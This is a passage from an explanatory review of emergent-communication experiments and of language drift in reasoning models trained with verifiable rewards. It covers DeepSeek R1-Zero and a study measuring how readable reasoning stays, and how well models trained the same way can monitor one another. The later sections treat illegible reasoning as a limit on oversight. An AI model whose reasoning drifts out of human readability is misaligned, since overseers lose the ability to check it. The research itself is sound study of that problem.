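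The main game has 1,000 objects. Each object has three properties, and each property has ten possible types. The listener picks one of five objects. The teacher is a program with one word for each type. Every agent has a speaking part and a listening part, which share the same representations of words and objects. In self-play, the agent describes an object to itself and then tries to pick it out.

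Without the teacher, the best pairs of agents invented a code that worked in about 99% of test games, even after the agents swapped roles. But one agent might say "blue" for different objects than its partner did, so each agent spoke one code and understood another. Translating such a language into English would require a separate dictionary for each speaker. The agents also told objects apart by colour and style and never learned to distinguish shapes.

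With unlimited access to the teacher, the agents learned its language and used it in both roles. The researchers then limited the teacher to a few examples. In every version of this test, the agent learned from whether each attempt with the teacher succeeded. Some agents could also imitate the teacher's messages, practise by self-play, or do both. This table shows the accuracy of agents that trained as speakers with 50 examples, where a guess is right 20% of the time:

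| Additional training | Speaking | Listening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 15.3% |
| Self-play | 24.7% | 22.0% |
| Imitation | 99.5% | 18.8% |
| Imitation and self-play | 87.2% | 98.2% |

An agent trained only by imitation produced the language almost perfectly but could not interpret it at all. With self-play alone, the agent performed close to chance because it had learned too little of the teacher's language to practise. When the two were combined, the agent could use the words it had learned to say to learn to listen. Self-play lowered its speaking accuracy by 12 points, but this gap almost disappeared with 200 examples.

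The agents did worse in a game about real things such as pelicans and forks, where the teacher mentioned only the most distinctive properties. With 50 examples and both supervised learning and self-play, they reached 50.5% as speakers and 62.3% as listeners.

Lovering and Pavlick describe their conclusions as consistent with those of Lowe and colleagues, although Lovering and Pavlick's agents did well without a special schedule. Both groups conclude that imitation and self-play work better together, but Lovering and Pavlick did not compare orders of training. Their agents also kept imitating stored messages throughout self-play, so the experiment doesn't show that supervision can safely stop once self-play begins.

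### Starting from an invented language

Other researchers have had some success letting agents invent a language before supervised learning. Li, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Communication Pretraining for Few-Shot Machine Translation*, describe their work as going in "the opposite direction" from that of Lowe and colleagues. They trained agents to describe photographs to each other without human captions. They then joined one agent's listener to another agent's speaker to make a network that could read one language and write another, and trained it on translated sentences.

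With 500 pairs of English and German sentences, the network reached a BLEU score of 8.4, compared with 4.3 for a network that started from random values. With 29,000 pairs, the scores were 25.9 and 20.4. Some of the improvement came from changes other than the game, including an adapter, which is a small component between the two halves of the network. With 500 pairs, the game alone raised the score to 6.5 and the adapter alone raised it to 5.2. With 10,000 pairs, the adapter alone did slightly better than the game alone (16.9 against 16.3).

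The network in the comparison had no earlier training. So the result shows that playing a game first is better than no preparation, but not that it is better than learning from the same sentences first and playing afterwards. Li and colleagues also report much better translations than those of the picture-describing agents that Lee, Cho and colleagues had trained on human captions and a game together. But those agents learned from captioned pictures instead of translated sentences.

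Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, transferred the invented language instead of the network. A trained speaker described photographs, and a new language model learned to predict the speaker's messages before training on a small amount of human text. They measured the result by perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between. Across ten human languages, training first on 2 million symbols of the invented language lowered perplexity by an average of 24.6% compared with training on the human text alone.

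Spanish text helped less than the same amount of text in the invented language, perhaps because the invented language was simpler and more repetitive. But increasing the pretraining data from 2 million to 30 million symbols reduced perplexity by a further 23.8% with Spanish and only 2.4% with the invented language.

The researchers also compared invented messages with English captions as preparation for captioning photographs. The scores below measure similarity to human captions, and higher is better:

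| Human captions in the final training | No preparation | Invented messages first | English captions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 30.8 | 35.7 | 48.0 |
| 50,000 | 78.3 | 82.8 | 88.8 |
| About 500,000 | 117.5 | 118.1 | 118.5 |

The invented messages helped when captions were scarce, though less than English did. This comparison isn't equal either, because the English preparation used 2.8 million extra human captions and the invented messages used none.

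It is less clear what the models learn from an invented language. When Yao and colleagues shuffled the words within each message, the language model kept about four-fifths of its improvement on Romanian. So most of the benefit in that test came from which words occur together and how often, not from anything like grammar.

In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen (2025) used a similar test to find the game settings that produce the most useful languages. They ran more than 1,100 trials in their main searches. The best languages used about 1,000 different words, while most earlier ones used fewer than 70. They were better preparation for learning human languages than every earlier invented language in the comparison, and better than a collection of Hindi text. However, the Hindi text was an outlier, and Mandarin, French and Arabic were still much better.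 "Human-like" here refers to statistical patterns, and a person would not understand these languages.

These results are compatible with those of Lowe and colleagues. In the 2020 experiments, the listener kept its invented word meanings and had to unlearn them. Boldt and Mortensen note that their test discards what the model has learned about individual words, so the model has no wrong meanings to unlearn. Yao and colleagues likewise kept only the part of the captioning network that processes the image, because also keeping the part that writes the words made the results worse. An invented language may therefore teach a network something useful about language in general but give it a poor start on the vocabulary. None of these experiments compared the two orders using the same amount of human data.

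A communication game can also help a model that already knows human languages. In *Learning to translate by learning to communicate*, Downey, Zhou and colleagues (2022) took a large model trained on text in many languages and trained it further with a game about images. In all four languages they tested, the resulting model translated better than a standard model trained without translated sentences.

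### Reasoning models trained with and without examples

Modern language models also learn human language first, in pretraining. Developers usually follow this with supervised fine-tuning on examples of good responses, and then with reinforcement learning. For mathematics and programming, they often use reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR), which rewards a model for a correct final answer regardless of how its reasoning is written.

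*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the dominant approach, but lists conflicting reports about it. One found that the two stages work better together than either does alone. Another found that too much fine-tuning may limit what reinforcement learning can add, and a third found that reinforcement learning works better without fine-tuning.

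The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, without the supervised fine-tuning. Its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what a model could discover. Similar thinking lay behind the early plans for emergent communication. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero and its successor, R1.

For each training question, R1-Zero wrote 16 responses. The training method gave each response the credit

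(its reward − the average reward) / the standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and that a right answer earns one point. Each right response then receives about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes everything in the right responses more likely, including any strange wording in their reasoning. DeepSeek also applied a small penalty for moving away from a reference model, but replaced the reference with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps. The penalty could slow changes in the model's language but did not require it to stay close to the original.

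R1-Zero's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single response.

For R1, the researchers first fine-tuned the same original model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style, then applied reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning and more reinforcement learning. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek said it used the initial examples because they made the reasoning more readable and led to better performance than R1-Zero's.

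Both reasons favour starting with supervision, but R1 differed from R1-Zero in several ways. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for the share of its words in the intended language, which made its reasoning more readable but slightly lowered its performance. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that the initial examples included reasoning from R1-Zero that human annotators had corrected, so some of R1's supervision came from a model that had already trained for reward. After starting with examples, DeepSeek still often saw R1 mix languages during later reinforcement learning.

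*SRFT* (2025) makes a more direct comparison by applying fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in both orders. Fine-tuning after reinforcement learning gave worse results on every benchmark. The researchers link this to lost plasticity, meaning the model became less able to learn from further training. Their evidence is that the spread of its predictions stopped changing after about 90 steps of fine-tuning.

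This supports the 2020 ordering result in a very different setting, but the comparison measured reasoning performance, not readability. The cause may also differ. Lowe and colleagues' listener did learn the words in the expert examples, but its other words could duplicate them.

There are other reasons to be careful with the analogy. Two agents inventing a code can call a colour anything as long as they agree, whereas the right answer to a mathematics problem does not depend on agreement. A reasoning model also has no separate listener. It uses its own written reasoning to produce an answer, which is closer to Lovering and Pavlick's agents talking to themselves than to a speaker and a listener adapting to each other. Finally, R1-Zero was trained on a vast amount of human text before reinforcement learning, so in the 2020 paper's terms even it resembles an agent that started with supervision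 and then drifted.

### Testing whether reasoning stays readable

Users of recent models have noticed unusual language outside mathematics too. Sullivan and Koller mention a program that translates the style of Anthropic's Claude models into plain English, turning "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge".

In October 2026, Sullivan and Koller compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K, a collection of school math problems with written solutions. They used three models that had not been fine-tuned before, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They trained each model five times with each method, for 30 runs in total.

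To measure readability, they cut each piece of reasoning off at ten points, from the beginning to nine-tenths of the way through. Three other small language models then predicted the answer from the text before the cut, without the question. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the original model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. Reasoning was scored as more readable when more of these predictions were correct.

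The last column below compares the two methods over all cut-off points, using the area between two curves, not a difference in percentage points. A negative number means RLVR produced less readable reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After fine-tuning | Readability difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

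The differences hardly changed when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy (−0.28, −0.18 and +0.01).

Sullivan and Koller argue that language drifts when a model has to discover new behaviour to earn reward. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, but it often kept going after its answer and made up another question, so the scoring program read the wrong answer. About two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn how to solve the problems, and their language drifted more. This fits the argument, but three models are too few to rule out that other differences between them explain the result.

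The researchers also had the five runs of each model read one another's reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, runs of the same model understood each other less well after RLVR than after fine-tuning, which suggests that each run had drifted in its own direction. A model may therefore be poor at monitoring the reasoning of another model trained the same way.

The experiment compares two kinds of training separately. No model was fine-tuned before RLVR, so the results don't show whether fine-tuning first would have kept the reasoning readable. The readers were language models, and people might have found different passages difficult.

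### Does limiting drift limit reward?

Sullivan and Koller also proved three theorems about drift. They measure it by comparing a model with an idealised distribution of what people would write. For a question *x*, reasoning *z* and answer *y*, the drift of a model π is

LD(π) = E_x [ KL( P(*z*, *y* | *x*) ‖ π(*z*, *y* | *x*) ) ],

where P gives the human probabilities and E_x averages over questions. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the model's probabilities match the human ones. It grows without limit as the model stops producing something that people would sometimes write.

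According to one theorem, RLVR allows unlimited drift. A model could move step by step towards always writing the reasoning people would be least likely to write, followed by the best answer. Its reward would never fall, because reward depends only on the answer, but its drift would grow without limit.

Another claim is that supervised fine-tuning puts a finite limit on how far a model can drift. A model that fits its examples at least as well as it did at the start must still give more than negligible probability to what those examples might contain. The limit may still be high, and a particular fine-tuned model can drift further than a particular model trained with RLVR.

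By the remaining theorem, any limit on drift also limits reward. The model with the highest possible reward always gives the answer most likely to be correct. People sometimes give other answers, which this model never gives, so its drift is infinite. Suppose a second model earns the most reward possible within some drift limit. Mixing a little of the first model into it increases its reward, so the mixture must exceed the limit. Otherwise, the second model would not have earned the most reward possible within it.

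Sullivan and Koller suggest that developers may therefore be unable to keep reasoning readable without losing performance. But their measure covers answers as well as reasoning, and the proof needs only the answers to change. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, people get it right 90% of the time whichever line of reasoning they write, and a model copies their reasoning exactly. If the model is right with probability *p*, also whichever line of reasoning it writes, its drift is

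0.9 ln(0.9/*p*) + 0.1 ln(0.1/(1 − *p*)).

This is 0 when the model is right 90% of the time, 0.14 at 99%, 0.60 at 99.99%, and infinite if the model is always right. The reasoning is equally readable in every case, so the theorem doesn't show that reasoning must become unreadable.

The researchers acknowledge that only the answers may change, but maintain that this is still language drift. They argue that when people usually get a problem wrong, human reasoning about it mostly leads to wrong answers, so a model that writes the same reasoning but gives right answers must be using the words to mean something else.

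This reply doesn't account for a model that reasons differently but clearly. The drift score measures how far a model departs from typical human responses. A new proof in plain English may be very unlike what most people would have written, so a model that reliably produced such proofs would have a high score even though people could still read them.

Keeping language legible may still lower performance in practice. Sullivan and Koller cite Jose (2025), who found that removing illegible passages from the reasoning of advanced models considerably lowered their performance. They also point to the slight loss in performance when DeepSeek rewarded consistent language. The theorem gives no estimate of the loss, and the researchers say that some tasks may need very little drift.

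They also acknowledge that they used only small models and one dataset, that the drift they saw was milder than in some advanced models, and that they did not test whether limiting drift lowers reward.
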